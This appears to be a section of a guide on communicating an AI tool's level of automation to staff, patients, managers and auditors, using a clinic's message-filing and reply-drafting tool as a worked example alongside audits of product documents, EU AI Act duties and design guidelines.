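Suppose the reteaching works, and all six staff now get all ten messages right. Then the supplier lowers the threshold for unapproved sending from 100 unread messages to 50. For messages 3 and 4, with 60 unread, the tool used to hold its draft replies for approval, but now it sends them. If nobody tells the staff, they will still agree on all ten messages but be right on only eight, because they were taught the old threshold.

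The clinic can catch this by running the same ten messages through a test copy of the new version before it goes live. If the tool's action changes for any message, staff need to be taught the new action, and the lesson can be very short: "From Monday, replies go out without approval when more than 50 messages are unread." Staff then repeat the exercise with new messages soon after the change. If no action changes, the clinic may not need to retrain staff, but ten messages can't cover everything, so IT staff should add some to test whatever the supplier says is new.

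The clinic should treat an update that changes only the AI model the same way. The tool may sort some messages differently even if the written rules are identical, and the supplier might announce only that accuracy has improved. The clinic should run more messages through the tool after this kind of update, particularly ones that combine something routine with something urgent.

A change inside the clinic also counts, such as the manager letting the tool reply about prescriptions. New staff should do the exercise when they start. For everyone else, the evidence gives little help in choosing an interval. The longest gap between a lesson and a driving test in these simulator experiments was two weeks, in Boelhouwer and colleagues' study, and by then people who had used the tutor were taking over too often. About a month would be a sensible guess for the first repeat, and the clinic could lengthen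 the gap if staff still answered correctly.

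## Audits of product documents

A clinic has to find out what its tool does before it can teach staff, and most buyers will start with the supplier's documents. Several research teams have audited these documents by drawing up a list of questions, looking for answers in what suppliers have published, and counting what they find. Such audits show what an outsider can read about a product, but not how the product behaves or what its users know.

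### Thirty agents on paper

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, audits 30 AI agents. Thirteen are business platforms, 12 are chat applications, and five mainly operate a web browser, phone or computer. The index covers fewer products than the previous one, but in greater depth. The team filled in 45 fields for each product, using only public sources such as websites, manuals, demos and terms of service. Seven researchers divided the fields by expertise, and a second person checked every entry. The team opened accounts where they could, but did not test how the products behaved.

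These are the main findings on autonomy, control and disclosure. The rows overlap, so they don't add up to 30.

| What the documents describe | Products out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Agents that start on an event and then work with no person involved | 6 |
| No easy way to step in once a task has started | 5 |
| A detailed record of the agent's actions and reasoning | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reaches a limit | 12 |
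| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous work, but no documented way to stop it | 4 |
| No default for telling people that they are dealing with AI | 21 |

The first figure is best read as a minimum because it leaves out HubSpot's Breeze, even though Staufer and colleagues describe the same arrangement in their own case study of Breeze. The figure covers products from Glean, Google, IBM, Microsoft, n8n and OpenAI.

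Breeze is one of the four products with no documented way to stop them, along with IBM's watsonx, n8n and Alibaba's MobileAgent. When Breeze runs on automatic triggers, the case study puts its user at level 5, observer, the role with the least control. Even an observer is supposed to have an emergency off-switch, so Breeze's documented controls fall short of that role's minimum. Breeze may well have such a switch, since the researchers recorded only that they had found no public description of one.

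Some business platforms let a customer stop all its agents or withdraw one from service, but offer no finer controls. If the clinic had built its filing and drafting as two agents on such a platform, a nurse who wanted to stop unapproved replies might have to stop the filing too. She might reasonably hesitate, because all 200 messages would then go to the inbox on a day when staff were already behind.

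The figure for usage monitoring matters to a practice manager who wonders whether the tool is working this morning. A notice that the tool has reached its limit comes too late to help much, and the manager won't get one if the tool has stopped for another reason. Products outside the 12 aren't necessarily better. Claude Code's entry under usage monitoring is that users can see how much context is used, meaning how much text the model is holding in its working memory, but a count of messages handled since midnight would help the manager more.

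Business platforms generally leave it to the customer to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The clinic's patients would therefore only find out that software writes some of the replies if the clinic decided to tell them.

Suppliers document control better than safety. A buyer can often read that an agent has a stop button, but will rarely find evidence that anyone has tested the agent for safety. The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields, and the blanks were most common in the fields on safety and on how agents deal with other systems. The suppliers of 25 of the 30 products disclose no results from internal safety tests.

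### The person who sets it up and the people beside it

On most of the business platforms, people set up an agent on a visual canvas. Staufer and colleagues rate this stage at level 1 or 2, but the finished agents often run at levels 3 to 5. The builder has seen both stages, but the builder's coworkers see only the running agent, and mostly just its results, such as a changed record or a reply in the sent folder.

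Staff can easily misjudge whether an agent needs approval to act. Breeze requires approval for actions unless the person configuring the agent chooses otherwise, but agents that start automatically can run in the background without it. A colleague who looked up the default could still be wrong about whether the agent working on her own customers needs approval.

HubSpot's *Run agents and review output*, a help page updated in September 2026, describes an "agent inbox" that could close part of this gap by showing much of what the clinic's staff would want to see. Users can filter the agents' runs by trigger and by status (in progress, failed or waiting for approval), and can open the reasoning steps behind each run.

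However, they would have to know that the inbox exists, and an administrator must first switch on several AI settings. Each user sees only the runs they have access to, and one of the sharing options is "Only me". Two colleagues could therefore see different lists in the same inbox and each believe they had seen everything the agents did that day.

Permissions create a similar difficulty. An agent started by an automation works with its owner's permissions, so some actions may fail if the owner lacks access to the tools they need. If the clinic's tool worked this way and its owner lost access to the message system after moving to another job, drafts might stop appearing even though nobody had touched the tool. The nurse would have no reason to connect this with a colleague's new job, particularly if she never knew that the tool had an owner.

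Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed business agent as a joint product of the platform and the customer, neither of which can fully see the other's part. The supplier's manual can't list the settings the clinic chose, and the clinic can't inspect the model. The clinic's staff also differ in how much they can see. If the manager built the agent, the fullest account of it is on a canvas that the receptionist has never opened and might not be able to read.

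Somebody has to describe the settings in plain language for people who will never see the canvas where the tool is set up. The builder is the obvious person to write this description but a poor judge of its clarity, because builders fill any gaps from memory. A colleague who had no part in the set-up could read the draft and predict what the tool will do with a few sample messages.

### Medical AI

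Medical products ought to be better documented, since regulators examine many of them before sale. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) examined 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the EU. All were in class IIb, a medium-to-high risk category. In January 2023 the researchers gathered what each vendor had made public, spending up to ten minutes on its website and searching open-access papers and the EU's device database. One researcher then scored each product on 55 questions, giving 1 point for full information, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none.

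The median product scored 29.1%, with a range of 6.4% to 60.9%. Most of the questions were about topics such as training data, validation and ethics. No question was specifically about the level of automation. One was about human oversight, and 13 of the 14 products had some information on it, so the documents were much better on this point than their total scores suggest.

The total score is a poor measure of how well a product's documents cover human oversight. SenseCare Chest DR Pro, which looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays, had one of the lowest scores, at 8.2%. Yet its entry in the EU database included a warning that the product "cannot be used alone for diagnosis" and that a qualified professional should give the final result, which would be clear enough for most of the clinic's staff. A product could also miss only the question on human oversight and still score 98%.

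The scores also depended heavily on journal articles. Products with published studies scored between 22.7% and 60.9%, and those without scored between 6.4% and 11.8%. Published studies are valuable evidence about accuracy, but a radiographer who wants to know what the software does at night is unlikely to look in a journal. The results are also dated, as they describe the documents available in early 2023.

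*The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024), a review of American products, came closer to measuring the level of automation. It sorted 104 image-reading products by their place in a clinician's work, using the summaries that the FDA publishes when it authorises a device. Triage software, which flags scans for earlier reading, made up 59%. Another 19% marked suspicious spots on the image, and most of the rest helped with diagnosis. For a single application, software interpreted the exam without a clinician's review.

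Two researchers checked each product, and only a small number of summaries were so ambiguous that they had to consult other documents. The public record for this kind of product therefore usually makes clear whether the software works before the clinician, alongside the clinician or instead of the clinician. The FDA's product categories depend on this distinction, which helps explain the clarity. Software that files messages has no such category that would require suppliers to be clear.

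The most recent audit is much larger but asks about other things. Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, collected 1,105 FDA summaries of AI devices from 2021 to 2025. A program searched them for words such as "usability" and "traceability", and a team of seven checked whether each hit was real evidence or a passing mention. They kept 519 summaries and marked each one yes or no on six principles of trustworthy AI:

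| Principle | Summaries with evidence |
|---|---|
| Robustness | 57.6% |
| Universality (validation across several sites, devices or groups of patients) | 33.5% |
| Usability | 26.2% |
| Fairness | 25.0% |
| Traceability | 8.3% |
| Explainability | 3.5% |

Level of automation was not among the items, and the search words included neither "autonomous" nor "oversight". The closest items were usability (how people work with the AI and how it fits into their routine) and traceability (logs and audits). The share of summaries that addressed usability fell from 36.2% in 2021 to 16.2% in 2025.

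The true shares may be lower still. Salih and colleagues dropped 586 summaries because they contained no relevant evidence, and calculated the percentages from the rest. If those 586 count as "no", the figures fall to 136 of 1,105, or about 12%, for usability and about 4% for traceability.

This doesn't contradict what McNamara and colleagues found. A summary can state that a radiologist reads every scan without reporting any test of whether radiologists understand what a missing flag means. Such evidence about the people using a product seems to be much rarer than descriptions of the product.

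Other audits of American devices have concentrated on clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* recorded study design, efficacy, data availability, safety and bias. A review of 1,357 devices, published in August 2026, found that only 2.5% were linked to a registered prospective trial, according to HealthDay. Hospitals can't learn from these audits how many products come with a clear public statement of what the software may do without a person.

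A count of products can also miss AI that comes built into other equipment. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that a substantial share of American authorisations is now for AI built into imaging equipment, and leaves the labelling of such functions for further study. Staff could work with a scanner for years without realising that it has an AI function.

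### Blanks, unread pages and old entries

A blank in an audit may mean only that the answer isn't public. Fehr and colleagues point out that vendors may tell customers and regulators more than they publish. An earlier review, *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that vendors' websites often required buyers to request a demonstration or consultation to see more material. Staufer and colleagues gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products.

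The clinic can make best use of a blank in an audit by asking the supplier about it before signing a contract. It could ask where the stop control is, who may use it, and whether it halts a reply that the tool has already begun to send. A supplier that can't answer such questions is more worrying than one that publishes little on its website.

Publishing an answer doesn't ensure that people act on it. McNamara and colleagues mention a letter in which the FDA reminded healthcare providers that triage software for strokes is not diagnostic and can't rule out a blockage in a large artery of the brain. The clearance documents already covered the software's intended use, so the FDA probably thought that some providers hadn't understood them.

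The review of marketing found significant discrepancies between vendors' advertising and the FDA summaries of the same devices. A manager who had read the summary and a nurse who had read the brochure could therefore expect different things from the same device. None of these audits would show which expectation was correct, because the researchers checked what the documents contained and did not run the products.

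Even an accurate entry goes out of date. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page dates the whole index to 31 December 2025. The entry for Claude Code says that a person must approve commands and file edits, but auto mode has since become the default on several plans. Someone relying on the entry today would expect approval prompts that may never appear.

Product documents seldom describe such changes in advance. According to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, a predetermined change control plan was reported for only 16.7% of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024. These plans set out the changes a manufacturer intends to make after authorisation. Office software has no equivalent that a clinic could rely on.

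The clinic can partly make up for this by testing the few most important statements. In a test copy of the tool, IT staff could press the stop button while a reply is waiting to be sent, then note the date, the software version and whether the reply still went out.

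## Rules and guides: what to tell each stakeholder

Suppliers of office software largely choose what to tell customers about a background tool. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, will remove some of that choice for systems it classes as high-risk. A weaker duty in the Act, already in force, requires organisations to help their staff understand AI. Neither provision would specify exactly what the clinic should put in a notice to its nurses, but a few guides written for designers and regulators come closer.

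### What the AI Act requires

The Act calls the company that supplies a system its "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". Four articles bear on communicating the level of automation:

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Systems covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Supplier and customer | Support the development of AI literacy among staff | AI systems in general |
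| 13 | Supplier | Provide instructions for use | High-risk |
| 14 | Supplier | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | High-risk |
| 26 | Customer | Assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform affected workers | High-risk |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It rewrote Article 4 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the old and new wording side by side.

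Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". They must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect and interpret the logs. The list doesn't mention triggers or what the system may do without approval. A supplier could hardly describe a tool's capabilities fully without these details, but since the Act doesn't list them explicitly, as it does accuracy, a customer would have to argue that the instructions should include something like the clinic's 100-message rule.

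The phrase "level of autonomy" appears in Article 14, which requires oversight to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
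- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it safely, for example with a stop button.

A good log makes most of this possible for the clinic's filing, because staff can move a message back hours later. But nobody can reverse an unapproved reply once the patient has read it, so staff have to check replies before they go out or phone the patient afterwards.

Under Article 26, the clinic would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, so it could not hand the log to a new receptionist without preparation. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives that they will be "subject to the use" of it, but this duty does not require the employer to tell them anything more. The duty clearly covers staff whom software assesses or supervises. It may not cover a receptionist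 who works beside a tool that sorts patients' messages, and the article does not mention people who join after the tool is running.

### Later dates and a softer duty to train

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as some employment systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment.

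Systems on the market before those dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A model counts as on the market from its first sale, so a private clinic that buys a listed high-risk tool in 2029 could have no right under the Act to Article 13 instructions if the supplier sold the first copy in November 2027. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply.

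Article 4 has applied since February 2025, and it covers the clinic's tool whether or not the tool is high-risk. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among the people who operate and use AI for them. Under the text in force since 27 July 2026, organisations must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any individual's level. Lawmakers made the change because they considered a strict duty unsuitable for some kinds of organisation and a burden on smaller ones.

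The change may matter little to the clinic, which could probably comply under either wording by sending everybody on a general AI course. After that course, the nurse might know a lot about chatbots and still believe that every draft waits for her approval. The exercise in which staff predict what the tool will do with ten messages would help her more. The law still requires organisations to consider people's knowledge and the context in which they use AI, and a clinic could cite that as a reason to train staff on the specific tool it uses. The European Commission must also publish practical examples of how to comply.

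### Which background tools fall outside

Most tools that file invoices, tidy contact lists or sort general mail will probably not be high-risk under the Act. A system is high-risk if it is one of certain regulated products, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. It is also high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, unless it poses no significant risk, for example because it is intended for a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a person's assessment. These exceptions don't apply to systems that profile people.

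The boundary of "preparing" matters for background tools because sorting always comes before somebody's decision. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives practical examples of where that boundary lies. According to the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation does not count as preparatory under the draft. A tool that sorts job applications by date might therefore be exempt, while one that recommends which applicants to reject would not be. The European Commission (2026) acknowledges that such guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

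The clinic's tool is harder to classify. Annex III includes systems for emergency patient triage, and a tool that decides whether a message about chest pain reaches a nurse is similar. Much depends on the purpose the supplier states, which under the Act includes statements in sales material as well as instructions. The software is probably outside Annex III if it is sold for "filing and draft replies", but could fall within it if the supplier's brochure says it will spot urgent patients.

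A customer can also make a tool high-risk by changing its use. If the clinic took a product sold for routine mail and set it up to rank patients by urgency, the clinic could legally become the provider of a high-risk system, with a supplier's duties. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier would then have to tell the clinic about known limitations and failures, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. The practice manager should check the contract for such an exclusion before changing the tool's purpose.

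A tool can be harmful even if it falls outside the high-risk rules. In July 2026 lawmakers clarified that AI used only for non-safety aspects of efficiency, automation or convenience is not a "safety component", but added that AI whose failure would endanger health and safety is one. That test is part of the rules on regulated products, so it would not by itself make an inbox tool high-risk, but the clinic would still do well to apply it. A tool that files unread messages from patients can endanger someone's health, so the clinic needs a full description of it whatever its legal class.

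Patients have some protection that doesn't depend on that class. The Slovenian regulator AKOS points out that the postponement doesn't cover the transparency duties of suppliers whose AI interacts directly with people. The clinic's tool arguably interacts directly with patients when it sends a reply by itself. Suppliers of text-generating software must also mark its output, and since 2 December 2026 this requirement has covered products that were on the market before August. But a patient who learns that software wrote the reply still doesn't know whether anyone read their message.

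### Microsoft's three items

Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, a guide for people who design its products, addresses the level of automation much more directly. Designers must tell users when they activate an agent and explain how autonomous it is by stating its triggers, access permissions and action rights. These correspond to questions a nurse might ask: what sets the tool off, what can it see and change, and what may it do without her?

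Microsoft scores each design from 0 to 3 on several criteria. A design that scores 0 or 1 for setting expectations about an agent fails, however well it scores on the others. At 0, users learn nothing about the agent's role, capabilities or autonomy. At 1, they may know that AI is involved but can't tell what will happen if they use it.

However, only a score of 3 requires a design to list all three items. A score of 2 requires it to set realistic expectations, though not necessarily at the point where people work, and the description of that score includes none of the three. A product could therefore avoid the automatic fail without listing its triggers, so the clinic shouldn't assume that an agent that passed Microsoft's review comes with a full statement of its autonomy.

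The guide also assumes that somebody is using the agent. It places notices at "entry points", such as the box where a person types a request, but a background tool may have none. The nurse sees drafts, but the receptionist has no entry point, so a design could satisfy the guide completely and still leave her unaware that the tool exists.

The IEEE 7001 standard, from the engineering association IEEE, handles this better in principle because it sets separate levels of transparency for each stakeholder group. A tool can then be transparent to an investigator but opaque to a bystander, and a buyer can ask about each group separately. Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI covers informing and training users.

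### When the overseer doesn't know the job

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines a series of assumptions that organisations make about the people doing the oversight, including that they know what to do. The EDPS found that many organisations give no clear instructions on when to step in, so operators are unsure whether they are expected, or even allowed, to challenge the system.

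Its Polish example shows that a formal power to override an algorithm can mean little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices used an algorithm that put each job seeker into one of three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the category, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. A manual stating that "the adviser can change the category" would have been accurate but misleading.

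The manager therefore has to tell the clinic's nurse, as part of her training, that she may reject a draft or stop the tool without asking first, and that nobody will blame her if the draft turns out to have been fine. She also needs enough time to read the drafts. Approving 50 a day at two minutes each takes an hour and 40 minutes. If the rota allows her half an hour, the clinic has in effect decided that she will not read most of them carefully.

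The EDPS goes further and wants a "presumption of automation by default" where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. The organisation would then treat the system as if it acted alone and plan its oversight accordingly. The clinic's drafts are officially at level 5 on the ten-level scale, because each one waits for a nurse's approval. If a test with planted errors showed that the nurse approved nearly everything unread, the manager should describe the replies as automatic in practice and have somebody check a sample of those already sent.

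The EDPS mostly discusses people who can intervene before a decision takes effect. This fits the drafts better than the filing, where nobody is present when a decision is made.

### Where the guides disagree

Microsoft wants users to be able to approve or reject an agent's actions before they happen. The clinic's filing would break that rule 120 times a day. The AI Act is more flexible because it requires oversight in proportion to the risk, which can include reversing an output later. For filing, the Act's approach is more realistic if someone checks the results. The EDPS's evidence also weakens the case for requiring approval for every action, since a person who approves out of habit adds little protection.

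The guides also differ on notices. Microsoft's rule is to always inform the user when an agent is activated. The clinic's tool starts with each incoming message, so applying the rule literally would produce 200 notices a day. The rule makes sense for an agent that a person switches on. For the clinic's tool, it would be better to read the rule as requiring a notice only when the tool goes into service, changes mode or stops.

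Microsoft and the EDPS disagree about explanations. Microsoft gives its top rating only to designs that let users easily review and understand the reasoning behind the AI's output. The EDPS warns that explanations can make people trust AI too much. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for invented patients. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately.

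The nurse could have the same problem if each draft came with a line such as "Routine request, no symptoms mentioned". She might trust the line and not read the patient's message. Showing the original message next to the draft would take up more of the screen, but would let her check the draft against it.

This guidance seems largely untested as a way of informing staff. Microsoft reports no user test of whether people predict an agent's behaviour better when they can see its triggers, access and action rights. The experiments the EDPS cites are evidence of the problem, but not that the guidance solves it. One found that 27 radiologists, whatever their experience, read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but it didn't compare trained radiologists with untrained ones. The AI Act's wording is a political agreement about duties, and the main duties for high-risk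 systems haven't yet come into effect.

### The clinic's automation description

An automation description for the message tool can start with Microsoft's three items and add what the Act and the earlier evidence suggest. The details here are invented. A real description would give names and phone extensions as well as job titles.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Message filing and draft replies |
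| Trigger | Every message that arrives in the clinic's inbox, day or night. Nobody has to open the tool. |
| Access | Reads the inbox and patients' earlier messages. Can write to the inbox, the Filed folder and the Sent folder. Has no access to its own log or notice settings. Works through the IT lead's account and stops if that account loses access. |
| May do without approval | Sorts every message. Files about 120 of 200 a day before anyone has read them. Sends replies in backlog mode. |
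| Needs approval | Every reply in normal mode. The duty nurse approves it, and nobody checks it afterwards. |
| Normal mode | 100 or fewer unread messages. Draft replies wait for the nurse. |
| Backlog mode | More than 100 unread messages. New replies go to patients without approval. Drafts already waiting still wait. Marking a message as unread adds to the count. |
| Stopped | Every new message stays in the inbox for staff. |
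| Known mistakes | May file an urgent message, for example a thank-you note that also mentions chest pain. May treat two similar messages differently. |
| Firm and soft limits | The program enforces approval in normal mode. "Leave messages about symptoms for staff" is only an instruction to the AI model, which may not follow it. |
| Safeguard now off | The old inbox rule that marked messages containing "chest pain" as urgent. |
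| Notices | A label on every filed message. A summary at the start of each shift. A bar across the inbox for as long as the tool is stopped or in backlog mode. |
| Checks | The supervisor reads 12 filed messages by noon, or the practice manager does if the supervisor is away. The duty nurse watches for notices until the shift ends. |
| Undoing | Move a filed message back to the inbox, and the tool will not sort it again. Nobody can recall a sent reply, so phone the patient. |
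| Stopping | Anyone on duty may press "Stop" at the top of the inbox, then phone IT. This stops filing and replies together. IT tested it on 27 November 2026 with a reply waiting, and the reply did not go out. |
| Version | Description 3, dated 1 December 2026, for software version 4.2. The IT lead updates it after any change to the software or its settings. |

The bar for a stopped tool should follow Microsoft's rule for error messages, which is to name what failed, explain why and offer two ways forward. The clinic's bar might read: "The message tool stopped at 7.05 because it lost access to the inbox. All new messages are here. Deal with them as usual, or phone IT to restart the tool." A nurse who reads this knows that no messages have gone missing since 7.05, which is probably her first worry.

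Writing the description can also expose faults in the arrangement. Whoever writes it has to record who watches for notices, and on Saturdays nobody does. About 80 of each day's 200 messages need a person, and they stay unread while the clinic is closed. Suppose 40 messages are unread on Friday evening. If weekend messages arrive at the weekday rate, the count passes 100 during Saturday, and the tool starts answering patients while no staff are there. The supplier meant the rule for busy spells, but it would also apply every weekend.

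No notice can fix that. The manager could ask the supplier to remove backlog mode or disable it outside opening hours. If the supplier can't do either, IT could stop the tool on Friday evening and restart it on Monday, though the inbox would be very full by then.

### Four shorter versions

Supervisors and IT staff need the whole description. Other people need less, and what they need isn't simply the first few rows. The receptionist who joined last month should get hers on her first day:

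> Software reads every message that reaches the clinic and files more than half before anyone has read them. It can file an urgent message by mistake. If a patient mentions a message you can't find, look in the Filed folder, move it back to the inbox and tell the duty nurse. Also tell the nurse if a warning bar appears across the inbox. To remind yourself about a message, flag it instead of marking it as unread, because the number of unread messages changes what the software does. The supervisor checks the filing, so you don't have to.

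This leaves out the account, the version and the word "mode". It mentions flags because she could switch on backlog mode without knowing it. It includes the last two sentences because she might otherwise worry about a job that isn't hers.

The manager's version is about decisions:

> You have allowed this software to file patients' messages that nobody has read. When more than 100 messages are unread, it may also send replies that nobody has approved. A mistake could delay urgent care. These permissions continue until you change them, and nobody else may widen them. Every Monday, check how many replies went out without approval. If the number is rising while the inbox looks steady, you may be short of staff. If an urgent message is found in the Filed folder, the supervisor will tell you the same day.

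Discomfort at the first two sentences is a sign that a manager has understood them. The weekly number is included because the tool answers messages that staff don't reach, which can hide a staff shortage.

Auditors want to compare what the clinic permits with what happened, so they are the one group for whom numbered levels are useful. The levels in this table are from the ten-level scale of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens:

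| Function | Normal mode | Backlog mode | Record to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 8 | 8 | List of filed messages, and the supervisor's notes on the 12 read each day |
| Replying | 5 | 8 | Text sent, mode at the time, and who approved it, if anyone |

The shift summary gives only totals and a link to the list, which is why filing stays at level 8. The auditor's version needs a short text as well:

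> The log records what triggered each action, what the tool did and which mode it was in. The tool can't edit the log. An approval in the log doesn't prove that the person who pressed the button read the draft. IT keeps earlier versions of the automation description, with the dates each applied.

The clinic has to decide how long to keep the log. The Act's minimum for high-risk systems is six months, but an auditor who comes once a year would then find half the year missing. Thirteen months would cover an annual visit with a month to spare, if data protection rules allow the clinic to keep patients' details that long.

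The patient's version has to appear beside the box where people write their message, before they press "Send":

> Software sorts messages sent here, and staff may not read yours. Software also writes some of our replies, and at busy times it sends them without staff checking them. If you need help today, please phone the clinic. If you have chest pain or another emergency, call an ambulance.

Each reply sent without approval should include a line stating that software wrote it, that no one at the clinic has checked it, and which number to phone if it seems wrong. Some managers will find this notice alarming, but that is mainly because of what it describes, so a clinic unwilling to publish it should probably change the tool's permissions.

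### Which items rest on evidence

Nobody has tested this description, and the support for its parts varies a good deal:

| Item | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Telling each reader their own task in concrete words | Czupi and Shi's experiment with 37 people and car displays, in which the names of the systems changed as well |
| Known mistakes | Singer and Jenness's experiment, in which drivers knew their duty but many overestimated the car |
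| A plain name | Teoh's telephone survey on car systems, which measured opinions |
| Backlog mode and its notice | Accident reports and cockpit research on unexpected changes of mode |
| Named people for each check | Interviews with companies that use agents, and cases such as the Polish employment offices |
| Version and date | Documented cases of outdated descriptions, such as the AI Agent Index's entry for Claude Code |
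| Triggers, access and action rights as the core | Judgement by Microsoft's designers |
| Separate versions for separate readers | Judgement, in line with the approach of IEEE 7001 |
| Twelve filed messages a day | One clinician's rule of thumb about X-rays |

The studies in the first three rows were all about cars, and none measured whether informed office staff catch more mistakes. The accident reports are strong evidence that hiding a mode can be disastrous, but weaker evidence that any particular notice works.

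Suppose the tool wrongly files one urgent message a day among its 120. If the supervisor checks 12 of the 120 at random each day, the chance of finding that day's urgent message is 10%. The chance of finding at least one such message is about 41% over five working days (1 − 0.9⁵) and about 90% over 22. The daily check will probably reveal within a month that the tool is misfiling urgent messages, but on average it will miss the messages of nine out of ten affected patients.

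The manager needs to know this, because "the supervisor checks the filing" sounds much safer than it is. To protect individual patients, the clinic would have to change what the tool may file. For example, it could restore the old "chest pain" rule and run it before the tool processes a message, or let the tool file only newsletters and other mail not sent by patients. Either change would alter the description, and the second would make the patient's notice much less alarming.

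The clinic can test the wording more easily than the arrangement. The next person to join could read the receptionist's version and then answer three questions without looking back: where a missing message might be, what the warning bar means for her, and who checks the filing. If she gets one wrong, the clinic should first assume that the relevant sentence is unclear, rewrite it and try it on somebody else.
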